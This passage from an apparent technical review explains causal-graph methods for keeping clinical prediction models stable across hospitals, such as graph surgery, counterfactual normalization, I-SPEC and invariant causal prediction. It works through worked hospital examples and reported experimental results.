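- In a mean shift, only the intercept changes. A faulty cuff that adds 5 to every reading turns 130 into 135 and leaves both effects alone.
- In an edge-strength shift, the effect of one cause changes. If a hospital prescribes half the dose, the drug might lower blood pressure by 10 instead of 20, while sepsis still lowers it by 30.

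The strength of an edge X → V is its natural direct effect, which is the average change in V if X changes from x to x′ while V's other causes keep the values they would have had under x. In the formula above, it is the number in front of the variable.

Subbaswamy and colleagues mark all three kinds of change as unstable edges. For an arbitrary shift, they mark every edge into V as unstable. For an edge-strength shift, they mark only the edge whose strength changes. For a mean shift, they add the environment to the graph as a variable with an unstable edge to V. Marking a single edge shows that the rest of the mechanism is stable, and some methods for removing unstable edges use that information. But if a model simply takes the recorded blood pressure as an input, any of the three changes can make its estimated risk of sepsis wrong.

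### The definition of stability and a test for it

A marked graph defines a set of environments, namely all those that follow the graph and differ only in the marked mechanisms. As defined earlier, P(Y|Z) is stable if it is the same in all of them. In terms of selection variables, this means

$$P(Y\mid Z,S)=P(Y\mid Z)$$

so that knowing which hospital a patient is in adds nothing to the prediction once the inputs are known.

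Subbaswamy and colleagues give a test that needs only the graph. P(Y|Z) is stable if both of these conditions hold:

1. no open path between an input in Z and the outcome Y contains an unstable edge;
2. the mechanism that produces Y is itself stable.

Whether a path is open follows from the d-separation rule, with Z as the set of variables the model conditions on.

As worded, this test misses some shifts because it covers only paths that start at an input. A model with no inputs, which gives everybody the average risk P(Y), has no such paths, so it would pass even if some cause of Y had become more common at the new hospital. Starting from the selection variables fixes this, since P(Y|Z) is stable if Z blocks every path from every selection variable to Y. The examples below use this corrected test, which follows from the definition of a stable predictor that Subbaswamy and colleagues had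 used earlier.

In the screening example with one selection arrow, the only path to check is screening policy → weight loss ← lung cancer. Weight loss is a collider, so using it as an input opens the path and makes the model unstable. A model that uses only smoking is stable.

The test shows only whether a prediction can change. An open path may carry a large effect or a negligible one.

### Pneumonia on chest X-rays

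A richer example from Subbaswamy and colleagues concerns the diagnosis of pneumonia from chest X-rays. The style of an X-ray is its text, orientation and colouring, which depend on the equipment and protocols of the department that took it. Some departments also see more pneumonia than others. The graph has four arrows:

- department → pneumonia
- department → style
- pneumonia → image
- style → image

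Departments may change their equipment, so a selection variable S points to style. Two paths connect S to pneumonia. One runs through the department (S → style ← department → pneumonia) and the other through the image (S → style → image ← pneumonia).

| Inputs | Path through the department | Path through the image | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and style | open | blocked | no |
| Image only | open | open | no |
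| None | blocked | blocked | yes |
| Image, style and department | blocked | blocked | yes |
| Image and department | blocked | open | no |

If the records don't include the department, the only stable option is to give every patient the average risk. The model that uses image and style becomes stable when the department is added as an input, because conditioning on the department blocks the path where it is the middle of a fork. The last row shows that style must stay in the model too, because without it the model can't separate the disease's effect on an image from the equipment's.

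In a hypothetical example, two hospitals each have 500 patients on the wards, 40% with pneumonia, and 500 in the emergency department, 10% with pneumonia. At the first hospital, 90% of ward images and 10% of emergency images are dark. At the second, these percentages are reversed.

| Patients with dark images | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Wards | 180 of 450 have pneumonia (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
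| Emergency department | 5 of 50 (10%) | 45 of 450 (10%) |
| Both together | 185 of 500 (37%) | 65 of 500 (13%) |

Now suppose a dark image shows a shadow that is nine times as common with pneumonia as without it. A model trained at the first hospital without the department as an input would multiply the odds for a 37% risk by nine and predict a risk of 84%. At the second hospital, the correct risk is 57%. A model that also used the department as an input would predict 86% for a ward patient and 50% for an emergency patient, and these predictions would be correct at both hospitals.

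The repair works only if the mechanism producing pneumonia is stable, which is the second condition of the test. In this example, 40% of ward patients and 10% of emergency patients must have pneumonia at every hospital. If the rate in the second hospital's wards were 20%, a selection variable would have to point to pneumonia itself, and no choice of inputs would pass the test. The model also cannot learn the risk in a department that is missing from its training data.

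A modeller might instead try to make the predictions independent of the department. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness in Health* warns against enforcing independence from a variable whose relation to the outcome is causal rather than spurious. It describes such causal relations as common in health. In the X-ray example, enforcing independence would discard the real difference between 40% and 10%.

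### Intensive care and the asthma graph

To mark a change of admission policy on the asthma graph from the previous section, the modeller adds a selection variable S pointing to intensive care. Two paths matter:

- S → intensive care → death
- S → intensive care ← asthma → death

If the records show who received intensive care, a model can use this as an input, which blocks the first path. Including intensive care also opens the second path, where it is a collider, but including asthma as an input blocks that path. The risk of death given pneumonia, asthma and intensive care is therefore stable.

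If the records don't include intensive care, nothing can block the first path. Then no distribution P(death|Z) is stable, whichever of the other variables Z includes. Even the average risk changes, because intensive care affects who dies. In the earlier invented numbers, 153 of 2,000 patients died at the first hospital (7.7%). If the second hospital has the same patients but sends fewer asthmatics to intensive care, 258 die (12.9%). The average risk was a safe fallback in the X-ray example because image style doesn't affect who has pneumonia.

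The policy for admitting patients to hospital can be marked in the same way. Butler and colleagues consider a model that predicts readmission with heart failure and uses severe asthma as an input. Heart failure and asthma are unrelated in the general population, but both lead to admission, and all the patients in the records were admitted. The two conditions are therefore linked among patients at a specialised hospital that admits only very sick people, but may not be at a community hospital. Butler and colleagues conclude that the model should preferably not use asthma. The test suggests that dropping asthma isn't enough, because the path admission policy → admission ← heart failure remains open, which means that the specialised hospital's patients have worse heart failure on average. Their main remedy is to weight each patient by the inverse of their probability of admission, which requires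 data on people the hospital turned away.

### Who draws the graph, and what errors do

People who know the disease and the hospital usually draw the graph. Castro and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a diagram lets others scrutinise the experts' knowledge of the biology and logistics. A modeller without such knowledge can try causal discovery, which uses algorithms to infer arrows from patterns in the data. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022), a study of deaths in American intensive care units, combines the two approaches by assuming a graph informed by earlier causal discovery on the same database. The researchers altered the age mix of the training hospitals, and their method attributed 29.5% of the resulting performance change between regions to age. This suggests that the method can detect a shift in age, but it is weak evidence for the graph's other arrows.

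Causal discovery often can't identify a single graph, because several graphs can imply the same independences. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest checking whether the solution changes from one fitting graph to another.

A missing arrow can reverse the result of the stability test. Butler and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether a patient will have severe dementia in two years. Its possible inputs are a blood or spinal-fluid biomarker and whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. Neurodegeneration, which nobody observes directly, affects the biomarker, donepezil use and severe dementia. Some clinics prescribe donepezil early and others late, so a selection variable points to donepezil use. Including the drug as an input opens the path prescribing policy → donepezil ← neurodegeneration → severe dementia. Butler and colleagues therefore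 recommend using the biomarker alone.

That recommendation assumes that donepezil doesn't affect how severe the dementia becomes, but it might, since doctors prescribe it to relieve symptoms. If the graph had an arrow from donepezil to severe dementia, no choice of these inputs would be stable. The policy would affect the outcome through the drug if the model left the drug out, and including the drug would open the path between the policy and the outcome through neurodegeneration.

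Data can reveal some of these errors. Pearl and Bareinboim stress that a graph has testable implications. The X-ray graph, for example, implies that within one department pneumonia is equally common among patients with dark and light images. If staff use a bedside machine for the sickest patients, and its images are darker, the training records will contradict that implication. The graph then needs an arrow from pneumonia to style, and adding the department no longer makes the model stable. The dementia graph allows no such check, because the unobserved common cause leaves the biomarker, drug and outcome all related with or without the extra arrow.

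Selection variables can be even harder to place. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose results researchers want to apply in New York, where people have different language skills. Age affects both language skills and how well the treatment works, but neither dataset includes it. Suppose the treatment helps 10% of younger people and 30% of older ones, and Los Angeles has equal numbers of each, so it helps 20% overall. If New York has the same mix of ages but people there learn the language earlier, the figure is also 20%. If three-quarters of New Yorkers are older, it is 25%. The language data can't distinguish between these explanations, so whoever places the selection variable has to know why the cities differ.

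Adding selection variables everywhere in the graph would avoid wrongly assuming that populations are alike, but Pearl and Bareinboim note that nothing could then be transferred from one population to another. An unnecessary selection variable can reduce accuracy by ruling out useful inputs. Leaving out a necessary one means assuming that a shift won't happen, which can leave the model exposed if it does.

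### Causes that resist being drawn

Some important differences between hospitals don't look like variables. Butler and colleagues list clinical workflows, policy targets, resource allocation and professional norms, and accept that these might be hard to represent formally. They argue that even basic graphical information helps in choosing a strategy. For example, knowing whether a shift affects the causes of a disease or its symptoms helps a modeller decide which inputs to trust. They want causal modelling to be used alongside a study of how each hospital is organised.

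The reply is convincing where a cultural difference acts through something the records contain. The dementia graph doesn't need to include the reason one clinic prescribes late. Whether the reason is a tight budget or a cautious senior doctor, the selection variable would point to donepezil. The reply is less convincing when a difference affects many steps at once. An understaffed hospital may order fewer tests, record symptoms less carefully, admit only the sickest patients and treat them later. An accurate graph would then have selection variables pointing to nearly everything, including the outcome, and no choice of inputs would pass the test. Butler and colleagues support their case with worked examples rather than an experiment comparing models built with and without a rough graph, so how much such a graph improves predictions still needs to be tested.

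## Building a stable model when the causal graph is known

Once a causal graph marks the mechanisms that may differ between hospitals, the modeller has to build a predictor that doesn't depend on them but uses as much of the other information as possible. In *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, Subbaswamy and colleagues divide the methods for doing this into three levels by how they remove an unstable arrow from the graph.

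### Conditioning, intervening and computing counterfactuals

Methods at the first level choose which inputs the model conditions on, and the graphical test in the previous section shows whether a choice is stable. But blocking an unstable path often means dropping an input that also carries stable information. In the X-ray example without the department, the only stable option was to predict the average risk, which does not use pneumonia's effect on the lungs.

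Methods at the second level use the **do-operator**, which represents an intervention. The notation do(F) means that someone sets F to a certain value, instead of letting its usual causes determine it. In the graph, this removes every arrow into F and keeps the others. Suppose F is a mark that some X-ray machines print on their images, and Y is pneumonia. P(Y|F=1) is the risk of pneumonia among patients whose images have the mark, and it may be high because the machine is on a ward with many pneumonia patients. P(Y|do(F=1)) is the risk if somebody printed the mark on every image. Printing the mark doesn't cause pneumonia, so this is the average risk across all patients. The modeller can often calculate it from ordinary records, without printing any marks.

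Methods at the third level compute a **counterfactual**, the value a variable would have had for a particular patient if one of its causes had been different. This can cut a single arrow. Suppose meningitis and beta blockers both lower blood pressure, and hospitals prescribe different doses of the drug. The arrow from the drug to blood pressure is then unstable, while the arrow from meningitis is stable. Intervening on blood pressure would cut both, so it would no longer carry any information about meningitis. The blood pressure the patient would have had without the drug still depends on meningitis but not on the dose. (To calculate it, the modeller has to know how much the drug lowers blood pressure at that hospital.)

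| Level | Operation | What it removes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conditioning on chosen inputs | Whole paths, often including stable ones | Records of the chosen inputs |
| 2 | Intervening on a variable | Every arrow into the variable | A formula that the records can supply |
| 3 | Computing a counterfactual | A single arrow into the variable | Also an assumption about the form of the equations |

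The levels are nested, so a modeller can rewrite any stable prediction from one level as a prediction at the next. If no choice of inputs gives a stable prediction, an intervention or a counterfactual still may. Ideally, the modeller deletes only the unstable arrows from the causal graph.

### The X-ray example without the department

Let Y be pneumonia, F the printed mark and X an opacity, a white patch on the lung. Suppose 20% of patients at a hospital have pneumonia. The mark appears on 80% of images from patients with pneumonia and 20% of the others, because the department with the marking machine sees most of the pneumonia patients. An opacity also appears in 80% of images from patients with pneumonia and 20% of the others, whether or not there is a mark. The table applies these rates to 1,000 patients.

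| | Have pneumonia | Don't have pneumonia | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity and mark | 128 | 32 | 80% |
| Opacity, no mark | 32 | 128 | 20% |

An ordinary model that uses both inputs will learn the last column. For the stable prediction, the modeller starts with the joint distribution that the graph implies, with D for the department:

$$P(D)\,P(Y\mid D)\,P(F\mid D)\,P(X\mid Y,F)$$

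The hospital's equipment determines only the third factor, P(F|D). The intervention do(F) deletes it. Adding up over departments then turns P(D)P(Y|D) into P(Y), which leaves

$$P(Y\mid X,do(F))\propto P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y,F)$$

The symbol ∝ means that the modeller calculates the right-hand side once for pneumonia and once for no pneumonia, then rescales the two results so that they add up to 1. Neither factor involves the department, so the hospital does not need to have recorded it. For a patient with an opacity, with or without a mark, the two results are 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the risk of pneumonia is 50%.

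Suppose two more hospitals also have a pneumonia prevalence of 20%. At the second, half of all images have the mark, and it is unrelated to pneumonia. At the third, the association is reversed, with the mark on 20% of images from patients with pneumonia and 80% of images from patients without it.

| Patients with an opacity | Ordinary model | Stable model | True at first hospital | True at second | True at third |
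|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With mark | 80% | 50% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Without mark | 20% | 50% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

At the first hospital, the ordinary model's predictions are exactly right, while the stable model's are correct on average but off by 30 percentage points in each row. At the second, the stable model is right and the ordinary one is off by 30 points. At the third, the ordinary model is off by 60 points and the stable one by 30.

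Stability is therefore a weaker guarantee at the second level than at the first. At the first level, where stability comes from the choice of inputs, the prediction equals the observed frequency at every hospital that fits the graph. At the second level, where it comes from an intervention, the prediction is the same at every hospital but equals the observed frequency only where the mark is unrelated to the disease. A later section examines how much this reduces average accuracy.

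In this example, leaving out the mark would also give 50% at all three hospitals, because the mark does not affect how often an opacity appears. Leaving it out would not work if style affected the image. Suppose the marking machine also makes hazier images, so that opacities appear in 40% of marked images from patients without pneumonia. The formula then gives 33% with the mark and 50% without it, and both are correct at the second hospital. A model that left out the mark would learn a risk of 45% at the first hospital, but the true risk at the second is 40%.

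The formula also contains P(Y), so the prevalence has to stay at 20%. If it changes, the modeller can insert the new value, as in the odds correction for label shift.

### The Graph Surgery Estimator

Subbaswamy and colleagues turned this kind of calculation into a general procedure in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, which they presented at a conference in 2019. Their own example is the lung cancer graph. There, aspirin plays the part of the mark and smoking that of the unrecorded department, so the prediction is proportional to P(cancer)·P(chest pain | cancer, aspirin). The procedure has six steps:

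1. Draw the causal graph and add selection variables.
2. Eliminate the unrecorded variables. If one of them is a common cause of two recorded variables, join those two with a double-headed arrow.
3. List the mutable variables, which are the recorded variables that a selection variable points to.
4. For every possible subset of the other inputs, write down the risk given that subset under an intervention on all the mutable variables. The intervention sets each mutable variable to the value the patient actually had.
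5. Use the ID algorithm, an existing method from causal inference, to find a formula for that risk containing only quantities the records can supply. If no such formula exists, the algorithm reports failure.
6. Fit the parts of each formula to the training data with any kind of model, and keep the formula that predicts best on held-out patients.

Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that every predictor the procedure returns is stable if the graph is right, and that if it returns none, no predictor of this kind exists. They also prove that the procedure solves every problem that choosing inputs can solve, and some others. The search through subsets slows quickly as inputs are added, because ten inputs have about a thousand subsets and 20 have about a million.

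The formulas aren't always as simple as the one for X-rays. Suppose doctors at different hospitals prescribe statins by different rules, and that a statin affects the risk of a heart attack only by lowering cholesterol. Family history, which the records omit, affects both who gets the drug and who has a heart attack. No choice of inputs is stable here, not even an empty one. Writing m for whether a patient takes the drug and c for cholesterol, the ID algorithm returns

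$$P(Y\mid c,do(m))=\sum_{m'}P(Y\mid c,m')\,P(m')$$

In an invented example, half of all patients take the drug. Among patients with low cholesterol, 12% of those on the drug have a heart attack, compared with 4% of those not on it. The rate is higher among those on the drug because doctors prescribe it to people with a worrying family history. The formula gives every patient with low cholesterol a risk of 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 4% = 8%. If 90% of the patients with low cholesterol take the drug, a model that used only cholesterol would learn a risk of 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 4% = 11.2%, which would change if the prescribing rules changed.

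When the outcome's own mechanism may change, no choice of inputs is stable, but the procedure can still produce scores that rank patients. It intervenes on the outcome as well and keeps only the factors that describe the outcome's effects. In the X-ray example, it drops P(Y) and rescales P(X|Y,F), which gives every patient with an opacity a risk of 80%. That risk is correct only where half of all patients have pneumonia, so the scores cannot be used as risks until someone supplies the local prevalence.

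### How well the estimator worked

Subbaswamy and colleagues first tested the estimator on simulated data that followed the lung cancer graph, with continuous variables and linear effects. The effect of smoking on aspirin use varied between environments. They compared the estimator with ordinary regression on all inputs and with causal transfer learning, which compares environments to find a stable subset of inputs. The other two methods each had 10,000 training examples from ten environments, while the estimator had 1,000 from one. They tested all three in 100 further environments and repeated the experiment 500 times.

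Ordinary regression predicted best in environments close to the training ones, but its error grew rapidly as prescribing habits moved further away, while the estimator's error stayed level. No input was safe to use, so causal transfer learning should have predicted the average, but in 70% of the repetitions it used every input, which made it the same as ordinary regression. When the shift affected the outcome's own mechanism, the estimator was again the only consistently stable method. These results mainly confirm the theory, since the simulated data followed the graph exactly.

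The only real data in that paper concern bicycle rentals. The task was to predict the number of rentals per hour (on a square-root scale) from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed. For each of two years, the researchers tested the methods on each season after training them on the other three. The true graph was unknown, so the researchers proposed one. The estimator had the lowest error of all the methods in three of the eight tests. It had a lower error than ordinary regression in four tests and a higher error in the other four, and its average error was slightly higher (34.7 against 33.9). Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest that the estimator tends to do better than ordinary regression when ordinary regression does badly, as in the third and fourth seasons. It did better in three of those four tests, but in the other, ordinary regression had its largest error (47.7)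 and the estimator's was larger (54.8).

So the estimator had no clear advantage on real data, and rentals are weak evidence about hospitals. With patients' records, the modeller also has to fit several submodels instead of one, a difficulty the simulations avoid. For the X-ray formula, these are P(Y), which is easy to fit, and P(X|Y,F), which is easy only because X is a single yes-or-no finding. If X is the whole image, P(X|Y,F) is the probability of every possible pattern of pixels given the disease and the machine, which is much harder to learn than the probability of disease given the image.

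Errors in submodels can also multiply. Suppose a model uses ten findings, each with its own submodel, and each submodel overstates its finding's likelihood ratio for pneumonia by 10%. The model then overstates the odds of pneumonia by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, and predicts a 72% risk for a patient whose true risk is 50%.

For the X-ray graph, the modeller can avoid this problem by giving each training patient the weight P(F)/P(F|Y). The mark and the disease are then unrelated in the weighted data, so a single ordinary model fitted to those data learns the stable prediction. In the example, 32% of all images have the mark. Patients with pneumonia and a mark get a weight of 0.32/0.8 = 0.4, and patients with a mark but no pneumonia get 0.32/0.2 = 1.6. Among patients with both an opacity and a mark, the 128 with pneumonia and the 32 without it then count as 51.2 patients per group, so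 the risk is 50%. The drawback, as with importance weighting, is extra noise, because only 40 pneumonia patients have no mark and each of them gets a weight of 3.4.

### The risk of death without intensive care

The mark doesn't affect who has pneumonia, so the modeller only wants to neutralise it. But intensive care affects who dies, so a doctor deciding where to send a patient may want to know the risk at a particular level of care, such as the risk of death without intensive care. That risk is P(death | asthma, do(no intensive care)), where the do-operator cuts the arrow from asthma to intensive care and sets everyone's care to the same value.

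Based on the patients outside intensive care in the earlier pneumonia table, the estimated risk without intensive care is 20% with asthma and 10% without asthma. The ordinary model had rated asthmatics as lower risk. The second hospital sent fewer asthmatics to intensive care, but their risk without intensive care was still 20%.

These figures depend on the **no-confounding assumption** that the records contain every fact that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome. Otherwise, for example, the asthmatics not admitted to intensive care are not representative of all asthmatics.

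Suppose doctors chose the 200 patients without asthma who got intensive care for reasons unrelated to their health, such as which beds were free. Without intensive care, about 10% of all 1,000 patients without asthma would then have died, the same rate as among the 800 who didn't get it. Now suppose doctors instead chose the 200 who looked most ill, and 40 of them would have died without intensive care, rather than the eight who did die. The risk without intensive care for the whole group is then (80 + 40) out of 1,000, or 12%. The hospital's records are identical in the two cases, so a modeller can't tell from them whether the risk is 10% or 12%, even with data on a million more patients.

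A quantity is **unidentifiable** when the graph allows no formula for computing it from the recorded data. If the graph shows an unrecorded severity affecting both intensive care and death, the ID algorithm will find no formula, and the Graph Surgery Estimator will fail. The modeller then needs more information, such as a record of how ill the patients looked on arrival. The failure is useful because an ordinary model would have returned a number without any warning, but it occurs only if the modeller thought to include severity in the graph.

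### Correcting an input for a drug's effect

Counterfactual Normalization, which Subbaswamy and Saria introduced in 2018, replaces an unstable input with a corrected version. Their main example uses low blood pressure as a sign of meningitis. Smoking, which isn't in the records, makes both meningitis and treatment with beta blockers more likely, and hospitals differ in how readily they prescribe beta blockers to smokers. Blood pressure is an unstable input because its association with meningitis depends partly on these prescribing habits, through the path blood pressure ← beta blockers ← smoking → meningitis.

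Suppose systolic blood pressure is 130 on average, meningitis lowers it by 30 and a beta blocker lowers it by 20. Two patients both have a reading of 105. The first takes no beta blocker, so 105 is close to the 100 typical of meningitis. The second takes one and would have a reading of about 125 without it, close to the normal 130. A model can use the corrected readings, 105 and 125, to distinguish the patients without using the prescribing policy. In the causal graph, the corrected reading has no arrow from the drug, which removes the unstable path, but it keeps the arrow from meningitis.

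The method builds a set of inputs as follows:

1. Start with all recorded inputs. Remove each one that an open path connects to the outcome through an unrecorded variable or through selection into the dataset, beginning with the shortest paths.
2. Go through the removed inputs again, taking effects before their causes. Put an input back if it no longer has an open unstable path to the outcome.
3. If all of an input's unstable paths begin with arrows into it from recorded variables, estimate the effects of those variables from the training data, subtract them, and use the corrected input.
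4. Leave out any other removed input, and fit an ordinary model to the final set.

In the meningitis example, the first step removes both the drug and blood pressure, and the third brings back blood pressure in its corrected form. The method can only subtract a variable's effect if that variable is recorded for new patients too, so correcting their blood pressure requires a record of the drug.

Subbaswamy and Saria simulated two hospitals for a similar problem, in which a treatment's effect on blood pressure wears off over time. The table gives the AUROC of three logistic regressions trained at the first hospital.

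| Inputs | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded inputs, uncorrected | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Corrected blood pressure only | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Corrected blood pressure and all recorded inputs | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The model that used only the corrected blood pressure reading transferred perfectly to the second hospital, and adding the unstable inputs back undid part of the benefit. The researchers then added random noise to the corrections. With enough noise, the model that used only the corrected reading did worse at the second hospital than the model that also used the unstable inputs, because the noise had destroyed real information in blood pressure.

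They also tried the method on hospital records from 27,633 patients, of whom 388 had sepsis that affected their blood. The main input was the international normalised ratio (INR), a measure of how long blood takes to clot. The others were age, seven chronic conditions such as liver disease, and five treatments that affect clotting. A medical expert helped draw the graph. The researchers set aside a third of the patients as the target population. They then discarded, with 90% probability, each of the other patients who had received a treatment but did not have sepsis. This made treatment a much stronger sign of sepsis in the remaining data than in reality.

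Because sepsis was rare, the evaluation also included the area under the precision-recall curve. This summarises the share of flagged patients who actually have sepsis as the model flags more patients. A random ranking would score about 0.02 here.

| | AUROC, biased data | AUROC, target data | Precision-recall, biased data | Precision-recall, target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs, uncorrected | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
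| Corrected INR, age and conditions | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The corrected model was less accurate on the biased data and more accurate on the target data, as the theory predicts. The difference in AUROC on the target data is small, but the difference in precision-recall (0.30 against 0.24) could matter to staff who have to answer false alarms. All the patients came from one institution, and the researchers created the shift themselves and gave the method a graph that included it. The experiment therefore shows that the method can remove a bias that the modeller has correctly described, using real and imperfect estimates of how drugs affect clotting, but not how often hospitals differ in this way.

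Subtracting an effect also assumes that effects add together. Suppose a beta blocker lowers blood pressure by 20 in people without meningitis but only by 5 in people who have it. Patients with meningitis who take the drug then have an average reading of 95. Adding back 20 gives 115, halfway between the readings typical of healthy and sick patients, so the model will underestimate their risk. The Graph Surgery Estimator doesn't need this assumption because, on the same graph, it uses the whole distribution of blood pressure for each combination of disease and drug. It can therefore represent a drug that works differently in sick people. But a corrected reading is easier to explain. Subbaswamy and Saria think that doctors would understand "the blood pressure if the patient had not been treated" better than most statistical adjustments, although they had not tested this.

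### Selecting causes or the Markov blanket

*Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues, 2024) describes two simpler recommendations that require neither interventions nor counterfactuals. Piccininni and colleagues recommend that a model use only the direct causes of the outcome, because the probability of an effect given its causes should be the same in every population. Lemmon and colleagues recommend the Markov blanket, which is the smallest set of variables that, once known, makes all the others useless for predicting the outcome. In a graph without hidden variables, it consists of the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

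The table applies both rules to the two running examples.

| Example | Direct causes on record | Markov blanket on record | Graph surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, department unrecorded | None, so the average risk (stable) | Image and style (unstable) | Image and style, combined by the formula (stable) |
| Pneumonia deaths, intensive care recorded | Asthma and intensive care (stable) | The same (stable) | The same (stable) |
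| Pneumonia deaths, intensive care unrecorded | Asthma (unstable) | Asthma (unstable) | Fails |

Selecting direct causes works well when the records include all of them, or at least those whose frequency or effects might change. That condition is most plausible in prognosis. In diagnosis, the useful inputs are mostly effects of the disease, and Ploddi and colleagues conclude that the rule is not useful there. The rule can also fail when an input is a direct cause, as with asthma in the last row of the table. Asthma is a cause of death from pneumonia, so a modeller following the rule would keep it, and the model would still learn the hospital's admission policy.

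The Markov blanket contains everything that improves the prediction in the training data, including the style of an X-ray if style happens to be associated with disease there, so restricting a model to the blanket does not address stability. It does shorten the list of inputs, which reduces overfitting and the chance of learning accidental associations.

Ploddi and colleagues searched for methods that help clinical prediction models carry over to new populations, and selected 18 of 1,761 papers. They report that such methods are rarely used in practice, and that those based on causal knowledge all rely on strong assumptions about the graph. One of the 18 papers, by Neto and colleagues, casts some doubt on Counterfactual Normalization's success with biased data. They developed a related method for diagnosis, which trains the model on simulated inputs that contain only the direct effects of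 the disease. They found that adjusting with development data alone was not robust when the shift came from selection bias, and that the modeller also needed data from the target population. This is a reason not to generalise from the sepsis experiment, though it doesn't refute it, because the two methods differ.

### When the modeller knows only part of the graph

Few modellers could draw a reliable graph of 20 hospital variables from their own knowledge, so I-SPEC, the successor to the Graph Surgery Estimator, learns as much of the graph as it can from the data. Subbaswamy and Saria combine the records of several hospitals and add the hospital as a variable that no other variable can cause. The FCI algorithm then tests which variables remain associated after conditioning on others, and adds an arrowhead only where the data support it. Where graphs that fit equally well differ on an arrowhead,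 FCI leaves that end of the line undecided. The modeller looks at which variables the hospital seems to affect and chooses which of these shifts the model should guard against. The last step resembles graph surgery, except that the resulting formula must hold in every graph that fits the data.

Subbaswamy and Saria applied this to the intensive care data described earlier, with its invented variable for the time of laboratory tests. The learned graph suggested that the hospital might directly affect 12 variables, that age was the only recorded cause of death, and that nine other variables shared hidden common causes with death. The researchers chose to guard against shifts in only two of the 12 variables, test timing and type of admission (medical or surgical), because both reflect hospital policy. They argued that a shift in a variable such as bicarbonate, a blood measurement, might reflect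 different treatment, and that predictions should respond to this.

They compared the result with the ordinary model and with a conservative model built to stay stable under all 12 shifts. The table gives each model's median AUROC after training at the first hospital.

| Model | Inputs used | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18 of 18 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
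| I-SPEC, two shifts | 13 of 18 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Conservative, all 12 shifts | 7 of 18 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

I-SPEC gained 0.01 and 0.02 at the other two hospitals and lost 0.05 at the first, even though the researchers had built a harmful shift into the data. Its predictions depended less on where it was trained than the ordinary model's did. When the researchers trained each model at two different hospitals and applied both versions to the same patients, the median rank correlation between the two sets of predictions was 0.86 for I-SPEC and 0.82 for the ordinary model, whose correlation fell as low as 0.34 in some repetitions.

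The researchers had learned the graph from the records of all three hospitals, so the second and third were not entirely new to the method. The final model was also an ordinary logistic regression without the two policy variables, so the experiment doesn't test the more elaborate formulas. It does clearly show that the choice of shifts matters a great deal, since guarding against all 12 instead of two lowered the AUROC by at least 0.10 at every hospital. The researchers could not make that choice from the data alone.

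## Learning what is invariant from several hospitals

I-SPEC compared the records of several hospitals to learn part of a causal graph. Other methods skip the graph and look directly for relations that are the same at every hospital. They need each record to be labelled with its hospital, a label that pooled training ignores. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that shuffling data from different sources together destroys the information about which patterns vary between them. In their example, cows stand on green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. This small difference is enough to show that the link between cows and grass varies, while the shape of a cow does not.

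These methods rely on the assumption that a relation that held at every training hospital will also hold at a new one. How reasonable this is depends on how many training hospitals there are and whether they differ from one another in the same ways that the new hospital differs from them.

### Invariant causal prediction

When the inputs are ordinary recorded variables, the modeller can test them directly. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the fact that an outcome's distribution given all its direct causes stays the same unless the outcome's own mechanism changes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, looks for sets of inputs with this property. The faster of their two versions works as follows:

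1. Choose a subset of the inputs and fit one regression to the data from all hospitals.
2. Compare the regression's errors at each hospital with its errors elsewhere. Reject the subset if their mean or variance differs by more than chance would explain.
3. Repeat this for every subset, including the empty one.
4. Keep only the inputs that appear in every subset that passed.

In an invented example, a model predicts death using disease severity and whether the patient had a blood test at night. At each of two hospitals, 40% of patients with severe disease and 10% of those with mild disease die. Half of the first hospital's patients have severe disease, compared with a fifth of the second's. Staff at the first hospital order night tests mainly for patients who seem to be getting worse, so 80% of the patients who later die have one, compared with 20% of survivors. The second hospital tests a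 random half of its patients at night.

| Inputs | Risk of death at first hospital | Risk of death at second hospital | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 16% | Rejected |
| Severity | 40% if severe, 10% if mild | 40% if severe, 10% if mild | Passes |
| Night test | 57% with test, 8% without | 16% with or without | Rejected |
| Both (severe patients only) | 73% with test, 14% without | 40% with or without | Rejected |

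Only severity passes, so the method keeps it and drops the night test. This doesn't require anyone to draw a graph or know how the hospitals differ.

If the tests have a 5% error rate, there is at least a 95% chance that every input the method keeps is a true cause, but the method may miss some causes. For example, if half of the patients at both hospitals had severe disease, the death rate would be 25% at each, and the empty subset would pass too. No input would then appear in every passing subset, so the method would keep nothing. The same happens with data from a single hospital. In a linear model, two environments can be enough to find all the causes if every input's mechanism differs between them. If each new environment changes only one input's mechanism, Peters and colleagues guarantee that all the causes can be found when there is one such environment for every input.

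Keeping only the inputs common to all passing subsets makes sense for discovering causes but is stricter than prediction requires. A modeller who wants a stable model could instead use the passing subset that predicts best. But a subset can pass because there are too few data to detect a difference. In the lung cancer simulations described earlier, causal transfer learning, which selects inputs in a similar way, usually kept every input even though none was safe.

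The outcome must also depend on its causes in the same way everywhere. If two hospitals define pneumonia differently, every subset of predictors may fail the test for invariance. The modeller can divide the data by hospital or year of admission, but not by the outcome or anything that follows from it, such as length of stay, because that division would itself create differences between the groups. Like the rule of selecting direct causes, the method may find few usable predictors for diagnosis.

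### Invariant risk minimisation

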